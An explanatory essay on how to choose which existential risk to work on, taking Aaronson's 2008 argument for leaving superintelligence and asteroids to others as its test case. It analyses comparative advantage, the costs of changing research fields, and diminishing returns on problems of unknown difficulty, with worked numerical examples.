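# Choosing which future risk to work on: comparative advantage, diminishing returns and neglect, with asteroids and superintelligence as the test case

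## What is the argument for leaving a risk to others?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The permanence matters because humanity could not recover from such a catastrophe, even if anyone survived. A household can rebuild its savings after a bad year, but not if it has also lost every means of earning.

Nuclear war, engineered diseases, the impact of a very large asteroid, and machines far more intelligent than people might all be dangers worth working on. Few people work on any of them, and no one has time for them all. A common reason for not working on a particular risk is that capable people already are, so one's own effort will do more good elsewhere. Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), gave this as one of his reasons for not devoting his life to superhuman machines, and he mentioned asteroid collisions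 as a similar case.

### Aaronson's post

Aaronson is a computer scientist who studies quantum computers and computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. He was teaching at MIT in 2008 and now holds a chair at the University of Texas at Austin.

He wrote the post in response to *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicted that by about 2045 advances in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people copy their minds into computers and live forever. At the time, the subject was usually called "the Singularity", which means a period of very rapid change caused by machines that outthink people. A superintelligence is such a machine, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

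Writers used the word "Singularity" loosely. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), applied it to any sudden jump in the economy's growth rate, including those that came with farming and industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who worked on the dangers of superintelligence, commented under *The Singularity Is Far* that readers should never discuss the Singularity without separating three meanings of the word. Aaronson told another reader that he meant the end of death and misery, for instance by uploading brains. So he had declined to spend his life on something he described largely as a thing to hope for, and it was mostly his readers who insisted on treating it as a danger.

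Aaronson gave five reasons for his choice. The most important, he said, was that easier questions, which someone would have to answer first, were still open. A very distant goal may also turn out to be the wrong one by the time anyone gets near it. Comparative advantage, to which he gave only three sentences, favoured leaving the subject to other people. The Doomsday Argument, a statistical argument that humanity's end may be closer than we think, tempered his optimism about a long and glorious future. Finally, his own experience of AI research led him to guess that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, barring some great surprise.

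### The steps of the argument

Those three sentences contain two premises and a conclusion:

1. Given how ignorant we are, there is "relatively little worth saying" about the Singularity.
2. Other people are already saying that little, and saying it well.
3. Everyone else therefore has less need to think about it.

Aaronson saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, and thought that others should arguably do the same for asteroids. He wrote that the rest of us have "correspondingly less need" to do so, since the more the specialists do, the less remains for anyone else. One can accept this division of labour and still think the subject enormously important.

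Aaronson's argument needs two further assumptions that he did not spell out. The first is that a newcomer would probably repeat what the specialists have said and would be unlikely to notice something they missed. The second is that the newcomer has something better to do. Both assumptions are plausible, but either could be false. For example, if only six people work in a field, they may have overlooked a great deal, however clever they are.

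The premise that others were already doing the job well had some support. Aaronson told Yudkowsky that he had read Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a global risk "with great interest", and he recommended it to his own readers. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length in writing what advanced AI would do to the world, and their debate later filled most of a book. But Vladimir Nesov complained in a comment on *The Singularity Is Far* that the world did not even have a research community that adequately understood the problem. Both Aaronson and Nesov could have been right, since Aaronson was judging the quality of what a few authors had written and Nesov was pointing out how few they were. Everyone else can stand aside only if the work is good and there is enough of it, and Aaronson addressed only its quality.

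Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, used the idea of a division of labour to argue nearly the opposite. Aaronson had ended his post by suggesting that the world might spread the Enlightenment to more of its people before it tried to transcend the human condition. Porter answered that humanity could not wait to finish one task before starting the other, and did not have to, since different people can do different things at the same time. He thought each person should therefore ask what matters most and where they are best equipped to contribute. Aaronson had asked himself nearly the same question and reached a different answer.

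### Asteroids and superintelligence in 2008

Asteroids are lumps of rock and metal that orbit the Sun, and some have orbits that come close to the Earth's. Most that reach us are small and burn up in the atmosphere, but a larger one could destroy a city. A very large one would do most of its damage by throwing up enough dust and soot to dim sunlight and make harvests fail across the world. Only an impact that large could plausibly count as an existential risk.

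The danger from superintelligence is harder to picture. The worry is that people might build a machine more capable than themselves, with goals that conflicted with human interests, and then be unable to correct it. Nesov stressed that people could repair a mistake later only if the machine's original design allowed it. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence would be made on purpose, probably in the hope of great benefits, which is why Kurzweil could see its arrival as a rescue while Yudkowsky saw it as a threat.

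In 2008 a sensible person could call the risk from either asteroids or superintelligence speculative, though for different reasons. The asteroid risk was speculative mostly in the sense that large impacts are rare. Nobody in recorded history has lived through one large enough to threaten civilization, and people who prepare for one will very probably not see it in their lifetime. But large impacts have left craters and layers of debris in the rock, and one coincided with the end of the dinosaurs. Geologists can date these traces and estimate how often such collisions occur, and the physics of a falling rock is not in dispute.

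Superintelligence had no such record, because no one had built a machine that came near to human ability in general. Estimates of when one might arrive ran from Kurzweil's few decades to Aaronson's centuries or millennia, and some writers rejected the whole idea. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described the story of the Singularity as sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. Hanson tried to supply precedents with his comparison to farming and industry, but it offered only a handful of cases, none of which involved a thinking machine. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes, and recalls that twenty years earlier the idea of AI taking over the world struck most of his own circle as "unconstrained fantasy".

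People knew roughly what the odds of an asteroid strike were, and the odds were low, but they did not know the odds for superintelligence. Knowing roughly how low a probability is helps a person decide how much effort to spend. It is much less clear what follows from a probability that nobody can estimate, as Aaronson admitted. In reply to Yudkowsky, he listed other upheavals whose chances he could not judge, including a message from extraterrestrials and a disease that ended civilization. He asked what he could do in such a position except work on things that seemed "interesting or important" and keep his ears open.

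### Three claims under one label

Aaronson called his argument "simple comparative advantage". Economists use "comparative advantage" more narrowly, to mean that a person can do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. His three sentences mix claims about who is suited to the work, how much extra workers add, and whether anyone can do useful work yet.

**Who is suited to the work.** Opportunity cost is what a person gives up by spending time on one thing instead of the best alternative. If Aaronson had spent a year on the Singularity, he would have given up a year of research on quantum computing. That seems a lot to give up, since the research later won him a prize from the Association for Computing Machinery, according to UT Austin's *Scott Aaronson* page.

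Yet Aaronson did not compare himself with the people already writing about the Singularity, and if anything his training suited him to the work. By his own account, he had programmed robots to play football at Cornell, had begun his doctoral years at Berkeley in machine learning, and would probably still be doing AI if not for quantum computing. That background made him a better candidate than most of his readers. He may still have been right to stay in quantum computing, because the choice between two jobs a person is good at depends on how much of one he must give up to do the other.

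The argument for leaving a risk to others matters to people who choose their work at least partly by how much good they will do. A scientist who studies quantum computers out of curiosity doesn't need an economic argument to justify that choice. Michael Vassar, another commenter, told Aaronson not to quit his day job, but asked him to go where the benefits looked largest when he was acting to help the world.

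Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of work, given the work already being done. It can be small even when the work as a whole is very valuable. A town may depend on its fire brigade, but if the brigade already has thirty firefighters, one more may make little difference. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of work adds less than the one before. When someone loses their keys at a party, the first guest to help checks the obvious places, such as the coat pockets and the kitchen table, and the tenth searches places that others have already checked.

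Aaronson's conclusion depends on this claim. He wrote that the rest of us have less need to think about these possibilities "precisely because" smart people already do. That reason concerns how many others are at work, so it would apply even to a reader with no special talent for anything else.

A little algebra shows how this fits with comparative advantage. Suppose that one more unit of work on a risk would do an amount of good *m*, given the work already under way. A newcomer could supply *p* units of that work in a year, and the same year spent on the best alternative would do an amount of good *c*. Joining does more good than staying out when

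*m* × *p* > *c*, which is the same as *m* > *c*/*p*.

The ratio *c*/*p* is the newcomer's opportunity cost for each unit of work on the risk. People with a comparative advantage in that work have a lower ratio than others. Under diminishing returns, *m* falls as more people join the field, but *c*/*p* does not depend on how many are already there. A person might decide to stay out because *c*/*p* is high or because *m* is low, and Aaronson's phrase refers only to the first reason.

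**Whether useful work is possible yet.** *m* can also be low in an empty field if nobody knows how to begin. Early work is then probably wasted, however few people are doing it. Aaronson pressed this point harder in the comments than in the post. If the Singularity was many centuries away, he asked, how could anyone know how to prepare for it, or know that the preparations would not do more harm than good? He told Nesov that he understood the case for taking the risk seriously, but doubted that thinking about it "at such an early stage" would help much.

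Aaronson's critics did not accept that AI research was known to be at an early stage. Yudkowsky accused him of confusing ignorance of how to build an AI with knowledge that the job was hard and far off. Aaronson replied that he claimed no such knowledge and was only offering a probabilistic guess. Hanson, in *Aaronson on Singularity*, answered that more study could reduce the ignorance, and that academics stayed away mainly because they found the subject silly.

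One of the three claims can fail while the others hold. If everyone working on superintelligence in 2008 had given up the next day, Aaronson could no longer have said that others had the matter covered, but he could still have said that it was too soon to do anything and that he was better at quantum computing. If someone had instead turned the problem into a set of precise mathematical questions, as Porter believed Yudkowsky had started to do, it would no longer have been too soon, and there might have been room for a hundred people rather than five. Whether Aaronson should have been one of them would still have depended on what he had to give up.

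Aaronson's two examples also rest on different claims. In 2008 astronomers knew how to find asteroids and calculate their paths, so hardly anyone could justify leaving the risk to them by saying that useful work was not yet possible. People who did so had to believe that the astronomers were enough, or that their own skills lay elsewhere. Superintelligence had so few specialists that it would have been strange to call the field crowded. Unless there was very little to say about it, a handful of people could not have covered nearly all of it, so the argument depended heavily on Aaronson's judgement that the time for useful work had not come.

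## Who should work on which risk?

Aaronson borrowed his phrase from economists, who use comparative advantage to explain why countries trade. The best-known example comes from David Ricardo's *The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In it, England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because its workers can make more of either in the same time. Ricardo argued that Portugal should still make wine and buy its cloth from England.

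The reason lies in the opportunity costs. The men who make a batch of wine in Portugal could instead make about 0.89 batches of cloth, while those who make one in England could make 1.2. If each country makes one batch of each good, Portugal employs 170 men, England employs 220, and together they produce two batches of wine and two of cloth. If all the Portuguese men make wine and all the English men make cloth, they produce 2.125 batches of wine and 2.2 of cloth. Without anyone becoming more productive, the two countries have more of both goods to share.

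Ricardo thought comparative advantage applied to people too. In a footnote, he imagined two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes. Both men gain if the better worker makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

Ricardo could assume that people wanted both shoes and hats, and that prices would show how much they wanted each. No market sets the relative value of protection from asteroids and protection from superintelligence, so anyone who applies his principle to these risks has to estimate it.

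### An astronomer and a computer scientist

Suppose that in a year an astronomer can do either 10 units of work on asteroid risk or 4 on superintelligence risk, while a computer scientist can do 12 on either. The computer scientist has an absolute advantage in both. But the astronomer gives up only 0.4 units of superintelligence work for each unit of asteroid work, while the computer scientist gives up a whole unit, so the astronomer has the comparative advantage in asteroids. The computer scientist has the comparative advantage in superintelligence, because each unit of that work means giving up 1 unit of asteroid work, compared with 2.5 for the astronomer.

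Suppose one unit of AI work does as much good as *R* units of asteroid work. Each of the two people can work on either risk, so there are four possible arrangements. The table gives the total value of each in units of asteroid work.

| Arrangement | Total value | If *R* = 0.5 | If *R* = 2 | If *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work on asteroids | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Astronomer on asteroids, computer scientist on AI | 10 + 12*R* | 16 | 34 | 46 |
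| Both work on AI | 16*R* | 8 | 32 | 48 |
| Astronomer on AI, computer scientist on asteroids | 12 + 4*R* | 14 | 20 | 24 |

The computer scientist contributes 12 by working on asteroids and 12*R* by working on AI, so AI is the better choice if *R* is above 1. The astronomer contributes 10 by working on asteroids and 4*R* by working on AI, so AI is the better choice only if *R* is above 2.5. Both should therefore work on asteroids if *R* is below 1 and on AI if it is above 2.5. If *R* is between 1 and 2.5, the astronomer should work on asteroids and the computer scientist on AI.

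Swapping the roles is never best, because *R* would have to be both above 2.5 to justify moving the astronomer to AI and below 1 to justify keeping the computer scientist on asteroids.

If the two people split up, comparative advantage determines who should work on which risk, but whether they should split up depends on what the work is worth. An astronomer who is convinced that *R* is 10 should work on AI, despite having a comparative advantage in asteroids and being much worse at AI than the computer scientist.

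The range of *R* in which skills decide who should work on which risk is also quite narrow compared with the disagreements about *R*. Yudkowsky gave his career to superintelligence, while Aaronson doubted that early work on it would help much, so their estimates of *R* could easily have differed by a factor of a hundred. For most pairs of estimates that far apart, at least one of the two men would have wanted the astronomer and the computer scientist to work on the same risk.

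### When other people's choices matter

As long as *R* is fixed, the astronomer only has to compare it with 2.5 and the computer scientist with 1, and neither needs to know anything about the other. Benjamin Todd makes this point in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with given resources.

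Todd imagines two people, Carlie and Dave, who can each do research or outreach. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 and 4. If there is room for both in outreach, they should both do it, for a total of 11 units. Comparative advantage starts to matter when the second person in a role adds less than the first. Todd takes the extreme case, in which the second person adds nothing. Carlie should then do outreach and Dave research, which gives 8 units, against 6 the other way round. Dave ends up in research even though Carlie would do it better and he would do more good in outreach if she were not there.

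Todd concludes that Dave has a comparative advantage in research, but by Ricardo's measure Carlie does, since she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4. The two measures give different answers because Todd is filling whole jobs. Carlie would lose 5 units of good by taking the research job and Dave would lose only 3, so if there is exactly one job of each kind, Dave should take the research job. The measures could also give different answers for the astronomer and the computer scientist. If a funder had exactly one post in each field and *R* were below a quarter, the swap would be best, because the computer scientist's 2 extra units of asteroid work would be worth more than the 8 units of AI work lost.

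Extra work usually loses its value more gradually. Suppose the first 12 units of AI work in a year are worth 3 units of asteroid work each, and any further units are worth 2. If the computer scientist is already working on AI, the astronomer's 4 units would add only 8, so the astronomer should stay with asteroids and contribute 10. But if the computer scientist insists on studying asteroids, the astronomer's 4 units of AI work are worth 12. The astronomer should then work on AI, even though neither person's abilities have changed. Todd accordingly thinks comparative advantage matters only when other people respond at least somewhat to what one does.

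He is unsure how much it matters in large groups. One more person hardly changes the value of work in a field of thousands, but might change it noticeably in a field as small as superintelligence was in 2008. This is particularly so if returns are logarithmic, because going from five workers to ten then adds as much as going from five hundred to a thousand.

Other people's choices also matter when roles are complementary, meaning that more work in one role makes work in the other more valuable. Todd gives the example of events and marketing, since people won't come to an event they haven't heard of, and marketing is useless without an event to advertise. In a more elaborate example, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each can work directly on a problem, or take an ordinary job and donate money to pay those who do. A direct worker costs $2. A Carlie produces 3 units of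 value in direct work or earns $4 to donate, and a Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. If all the Daves donate, they raise $60, enough to pay all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 of the Carlies donate instead, they raise $80, enough to pay the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn the money, even though the Carlies could earn twice as much.

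Here Todd's answer agrees with Ricardo's, since a Dave gives up half a unit of direct work for each dollar and a Carlie gives up three-quarters. Opportunity cost per unit also determines who should do which job when total output is the product of the two kinds of work, as in an appendix where Todd lowers Dave's outreach from 4 units to 3. Sending Dave to research then gives a product of 7, compared with 6 for sending Carlie. With the original 4 units, sending Carlie would have been better, by 8 to 7.

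Asteroid work and AI work are barely complementary. A telescope finds the same asteroids whether or not anyone is studying superintelligence. The only obvious link is that humanity has to survive both dangers. If there were a one in ten chance that superintelligence would destroy everything, preventing an asteroid impact would lose roughly a tenth of its long-term value, because one time in ten humanity would be destroyed anyway. That reduction is too small to determine which risk someone should work on.

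Within each field, though, the roles depend heavily on one another. A research group needs people who can raise money, manage staff and explain results, as well as people who have ideas, so someone with no gift for the central research on a risk may still be the person the researchers most need. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and another man, Matt, were each considering whether to run the organisation or to earn money for it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. Todd thinks this was right even if, leaving Matt's abilities aside, he might have done more good by earning.

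If returns increase, so that each unit of work adds more than the last, people may do best to all work on the same activity instead of dividing the work. In an example from Todd's appendix, Carlie and Dave produce 100 units of value if they both do outreach but only 50 if they split up. A very young field could plausibly go through a stage like this, if two researchers who read and correct each other's work get more than twice as much done as one. Diminishing returns would set in later, once the field had enough researchers.

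### Best at what, and compared with whom?

People who invoke comparative advantage often mean only that everyone should do what they are best at. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes job candidates at the Centre for Effective Altruism who reasoned this way. A candidate might be the best person in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database, a skill the Centre doesn't need. The candidate concludes that they should stay in their current job and leave the Centre's jobs to people with a comparative advantage in them. This reasoning is mistaken because it considers only how good people are at various tasks and ignores how much anyone needs the tasks done. The world may have more use for a below-average graphic designer at the right organisation than for the best database optimiser at another.

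A reader of the post added an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, and his neighbour Kaitlyn needs four. But James could earn $30,000 in his two hours by filming a commercial, and Kaitlyn could earn only $50 in her four, so she should mow the lawn. The reader argued that even if James were the best in the world at mowing lawns and no better than other celebrities at commercials, he should still film the commercial because it pays more.

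Aaronson, likewise, needed some idea of what a year of each kind of work was worth, as well as his skill at quantum computing, to make his choice, just as James needs to know what he earns for a commercial.

Todd defines personal fit as how productive someone would be in a job over the long run, compared with the average of the other people likely to take it. Compared with the computer scientist, the astronomer is 83% as productive on asteroids and 33% as productive on AI, so the astronomer fits asteroid work much better. Todd estimates how much good a person would do by multiplying personal fit by the value of the role in general. A role that fits poorly can still be the right choice if it is valuable enough, as AI work is for the astronomer when *R* is above 2.5.

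Comparative advantage is harder to judge than personal fit, because it also depends on what other people could do in every job open to them. A person's comparative advantage can even reverse when they are compared with someone else. Suppose the astronomer has a colleague who can do 10 units of asteroid work or 2 of AI work. The colleague gives up 5 units of asteroid work for each unit of AI work, while the astronomer gives up only 2.5. The astronomer therefore has a comparative advantage in AI when compared with the colleague, despite having one in asteroids when compared with the computer scientist. If an observatory had to lend one of the two to an AI project, it should send the astronomer.

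People tend to compare themselves with whoever is nearby. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* gives the example of a talented programmer with some ability as a manager. Her comparative advantage is in programming when she is compared with most of the world, but it may be in management when she is compared with the other programmers at her company. Todd warns that people whose friends are unusually good at something may wrongly conclude that they should leave it to others, even though the skill is rare in the wider community. Someone deciding whether to work on superintelligence should compare themselves with the people who might realistically do that work, including those who will join in the next few years. If many good managers are about to enter a field, a person who retrains as a manager to fill today's gap may find that others have already filled it.

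Because of these difficulties, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* concludes that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. It works well when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, but that hardly ever happens. A candidate normally doesn't know who else is applying, but the employer does, so the post advises applying and letting the employer compare. Todd is more hopeful about the idea but gives similar advice. He suggests starting with the job in which one would do the most good if nobody else reacted to one's choice, then adjusting for any evidence about other people. One can ask an employer how much the next best candidate would achieve and what that person would do if turned down.

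That seems right for most people choosing between risks. The astronomer can decide sensibly without knowing the computer scientist's abilities, by asking whether a unit of AI work is worth more than 2.5 units of asteroid work, given the work others are doing. The full comparison is worth making in a small group whose members know one another and will change their plans. Otherwise the phrase "comparative advantage" mostly gives people a respectable reason to keep doing what they were already doing. Effective Altruism Concepts raises a related concern, that the idea can encourage people to treat their present skills as fixed.

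### What it costs to change fields

The astronomer would presumably get better at AI work with practice. Suppose the astronomer does 4 units a year for the first three years after moving and 8 units a year for the next seven. That makes 68 units of AI work in ten years, compared with 100 units of asteroid work if the astronomer had stayed. Over the decade, the astronomer then gives up about 1.5 units of asteroid work for each unit of AI work, rather than 2.5. Whether real scientists recover like this after a move is partly an empirical question.

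Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further a piece of research departs from its author's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields and career stages, among more and less productive researchers, and under different arrangements for collaboration and funding. It also appeared in research on Covid-19. Nobody could have specialised in Covid-19 before the pandemic, but many scientists had spent years on closely related viruses. So even when a danger is new, some scientists can be better prepared to work on it than others.

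In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer questioned the paper's use of journals instead of fields in its analysis and thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the rewards might come later and that changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern. Late rewards would matter a good deal to someone moving into a young field, where even an excellent paper may wait years for citations because few people work on the problem.

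Part of the penalty may also fall on the scientist's reputation rather than on the work. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, note that established researchers who change fields leave behind their expertise, reputation and professional contacts. Only the loss of expertise directly lowers the quality of their later work. A researcher who wants to reduce a risk should care less about losing reputation than one who wants a professorship, although reputation still helps because people have to read work before they can act on it.

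Xiang and colleagues looked for the penalty among people who had little reputation to lose. They studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. Nearly two in five applicants wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. To measure the distance of each move, the researchers compared the words in the abstracts of papers in the two subjects. A move from physics to astronomy is about average on this measure, and one from psychology to neuroscience is about twice as long.

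After allowing for grades and other differences, they found that the average move lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%, about as much as a drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade point average. Among those who enrolled, the average mover was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than a student who had stayed in the same subject. Movers published about as much as the others and their papers were cited about as often, but they were no more likely to be among the stars of their year.

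These disadvantages are modest, but they may understate the difficulty of moving, since an admissions committee had already selected the students who enrolled. The researchers also warn that they cannot show that moving itself delayed anyone's degree. The committee's preferences are weak evidence about usefulness. Xiang and colleagues note that physicists helped launch molecular biology and that psychologists changed how economists think about decisions. A newcomer may do worse than a specialist on average and still contribute an idea no specialist would have had, which was one of the possibilities Aaronson's argument left out.

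Scientists seem reluctant to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how much money it takes to persuade them. The National Institutes of Health, which fund much of America's medical research, sometimes hold competitions that set aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours (Myers, 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*). Myers used a program that scores how similar two texts are to compare each competition's topic with the earlier papers of scientists who might have entered. He then used their decisions about whether to enter to infer that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30%, which is more than any of the Institutes' common grants provides.

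Scientists were also reluctant to make fairly small moves. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and lists three possible next projects, each less similar than the last by one standard deviation: a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. All three would keep the scientist in virology, yet scientists valued one standard deviation of extra similarity as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) likewise reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money in the decision to apply.

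The difficulty of persuading scientists to move from one virus to another doesn't show that a move from asteroids to superintelligence is hopeless. Myers measured what scientists would accept in return for moving, which depends on their tastes as well as their abilities, and someone who already wants to work on superintelligence doesn't need persuading. Biomedical scientists also face costs that theorists don't, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. The topics in these competitions were mostly gaps in established medical research, so we can infer little from the results about a subject whose basic questions are still open.

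Myers did find reasons to think that paying scientists to change topics can work. Competition winners published more than comparable losers and shifted towards the chosen topic, though both changes faded after four to five years. The targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra cost. He knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories. Funders who want more people to work on a neglected risk could offer such grants.

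It is hard to predict whether a young field will be easier or harder to enter than an established one. A newcomer to medicine has to learn decades of results. Research on superintelligence had no such backlog in 2008, so even a complete beginner was not far behind the specialists. But beginners also had few supervisors or textbooks to learn from, and few colleagues to point out mistakes. Studies of doctoral admissions and citations cannot easily measure either effect, because they need fields that already have degree courses and journals. They also don't measure how valuable work in the new field is relative to work in the old one. The astronomer in the example gets 60% less done after moving but should still move if *R* is high enough.

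AI may be making such moves easier. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents can act as translators for researchers in an unfamiliar subject, helping them get started and ask informed questions. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined the publications of 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of authors published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. The scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI-assisted writing moved between fields the most, but they had already done so before language models became common. The paper does not claim that AI caused the increase, and the increase does not show that moves have become more successful.

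Experience seems to have kept much of its value, at least until recently. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), which covers 2010 to 2025, finds that researchers with more previous work on a paper's main topic still tend to have more impact. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the advantage may already be smaller.

If AI tools help newcomers more than specialists, they will also make comparative advantage less important. Suppose the tools let the astronomer do 8 units of AI work a year instead of 4, and the other figures stay the same. The astronomer's opportunity cost falls to 1.25 units of asteroid work for each unit of AI work. Splitting up is then best only if *R* is between 1 and 1.25, and otherwise both people should work on the same risk. If the tools instead doubled everyone's output in both fields, the opportunity costs would not change.

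## Is the next person's work worth less than the last person's?

The astronomer and the computer scientist could each choose a risk once they knew *R*, the value of a unit of AI work compared with a unit of asteroid work. But *R* depends on how much other people have already done about each risk. Aaronson assumed that extra work on a risk is worth less as more gets done. He didn't say how quickly its value falls, and his conclusion depends on that rate. If the thousandth researcher adds nearly as much as the tenth, a crowded field is no reason to stay away, but a handful of specialists is enough if even the tenth adds almost nothing.

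### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a rate in a series of essays in 2014. The first essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, is about problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, building a superintelligence, and writing a concrete description of human values.

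He supposes that a certain amount of work, *D*, solves the problem completely, and that any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D* in advance. As a rough test of this kind of ignorance, he suggests that a person should be unable to name any amount *X* such that *D* has more than a 30% chance of lying between *X* and 10*X*. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Someone this ignorant has little reason to think that *D* lies between 100 and 1,000 units of work rather than between 1,000 and 10,000. Their belief therefore spreads roughly evenly over the logarithm of *D*, with about the same probability for each factor of ten.
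2. Let *a* be the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and *b* the most. The chance that a total of *x* units is enough is the share of the range that *x* has covered, which is ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). Each doubling of *x* adds the same amount to this chance, so returns are logarithmic.
3. The chance that one more unit of work brings success is the slope of that curve, *k*/*x*, where *k* is 1/ln(*b*/*a*).

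Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with a quarter of the probability in each factor of ten. The chance of success is then 25% after 100 researcher-years, 50% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. Here *k* is about 0.11, so the 101st researcher-year has about one chance in 920 of solving the problem, and the 1,001st has about one in 9,200. If every researcher contributes one year, the 101st researcher adds about ten times as much as the 1,001st. The same applies to two problems that differ only in how much work people have done on them.

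Those odds apply before anyone starts. After *x* researcher-years without success, the problem can't be one of the easy ones, which raises the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds to 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*x*)). In the example, the chance is one in 690 after 100 fruitless researcher-years and one in 4,600 after 1,000, so it falls by a factor of about seven rather than ten. Cotton-Barratt also considers representing extreme ignorance with a Pareto distribution, under which the factor is ten even after failure. Under both methods, the value of the next researcher-year falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*.

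*x* is all the work done so far, not the number of people now employed. A field with 100 researchers may have decades of work behind it or hardly any. The number of researchers is still a fair guide for comparing two fields that have grown at the same steady rate, because each year's work is then the same fraction of the total in both.

### From a chance of success to a value

Cotton-Barratt calculates the value of the next unit by multiplying *k*/*x* by the benefit of having the solution. Someone will probably solve a soluble problem eventually, so he usually counts only the benefit of having the solution sooner. In a rough estimate for nuclear fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, an extra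 dollar yields roughly $22 of benefit.

Such estimates can still be useful when the guess about difficulty is very uncertain, because the guess enters only through a logarithm. If the hardest plausible version of a problem would take ten times the work done so far, 1/ln(*b*/*x*) is 0.43. If it would take a million times as much, the value is 0.07, only six times smaller.

*k* can also be far lower because a task is impossible, or won't be possible soon. Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, however little work others have done on one, and nobody will send people to another star soon. One reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked how long a person should expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of the work should be multiplied by the probability that the task is possible at all. If that probability were one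 in ten, it would cancel the whole advantage of the 101st researcher over the 1,001st.

Aaronson's doubts in 2008 were mostly of this kind. He thought it was too early to do useful work on the Singularity, which amounts to saying that *k* was tiny. Someone who agreed with him could accept the whole derivation and still stay in quantum computing.

### When the *k*/*x* rule fails

The rule doesn't apply to tasks of known difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of supplying a laptop to every child. The work is repetitive and its cost is fairly predictable, so the thousandth laptop helps about as much as the hundredth.

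It also fails if a problem has a large fixed part. Suppose the earlier problem, which might take 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, also requires 1,000 researcher-years of routine work. No one can succeed in the first 1,010 researcher-years, but the chance of success then reaches 25% by 1,100 and 50% by 2,000. A researcher who arrives after 1,100 researcher-years has a much better chance of finishing the job than one who arrives after 100, although far more people have come before. If everyone instead knows a slow method that will solve the problem after 100,000 units of work, returns may be logarithmic while people look for a shortcut, but the chance of success jumps when the slow work is complete.

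The formula *k*/*x* is also unreliable when *x* is very small or very large. As *x* approaches zero, *k*/*x* grows without limit, which would make the first hour of work on an untouched problem enormously valuable. If a problem has already received more work than anyone thought it could need, it is either solved or a different kind of problem than people assumed.

People can often see that success is not close, as with fusion power, but Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work still brings the eventual solution forward. If researchers are doing 1,000 researcher-years of work a year when they succeed, one extra researcher-year today lets them succeed a thousandth of a year sooner. For a danger that could strike on any day, that means about nine fewer hours of exposure. This holds even if the extra work is dull groundwork, but only if other people would otherwise have had to do it and they keep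 working as much as before.

### A field of many problems

Most risks involve many problems, some much harder than others. Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual, not just expected, returns to work across a whole field should be roughly logarithmic. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several factors of ten, that harder problems are not generally more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

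Imagine ten problems that take about 1 unit of work each, ten that take 10, and ten that take 100. The first ten solutions take 10 units in all, the next ten take 100, and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch does about as much good as the batch before but takes ten times the work.

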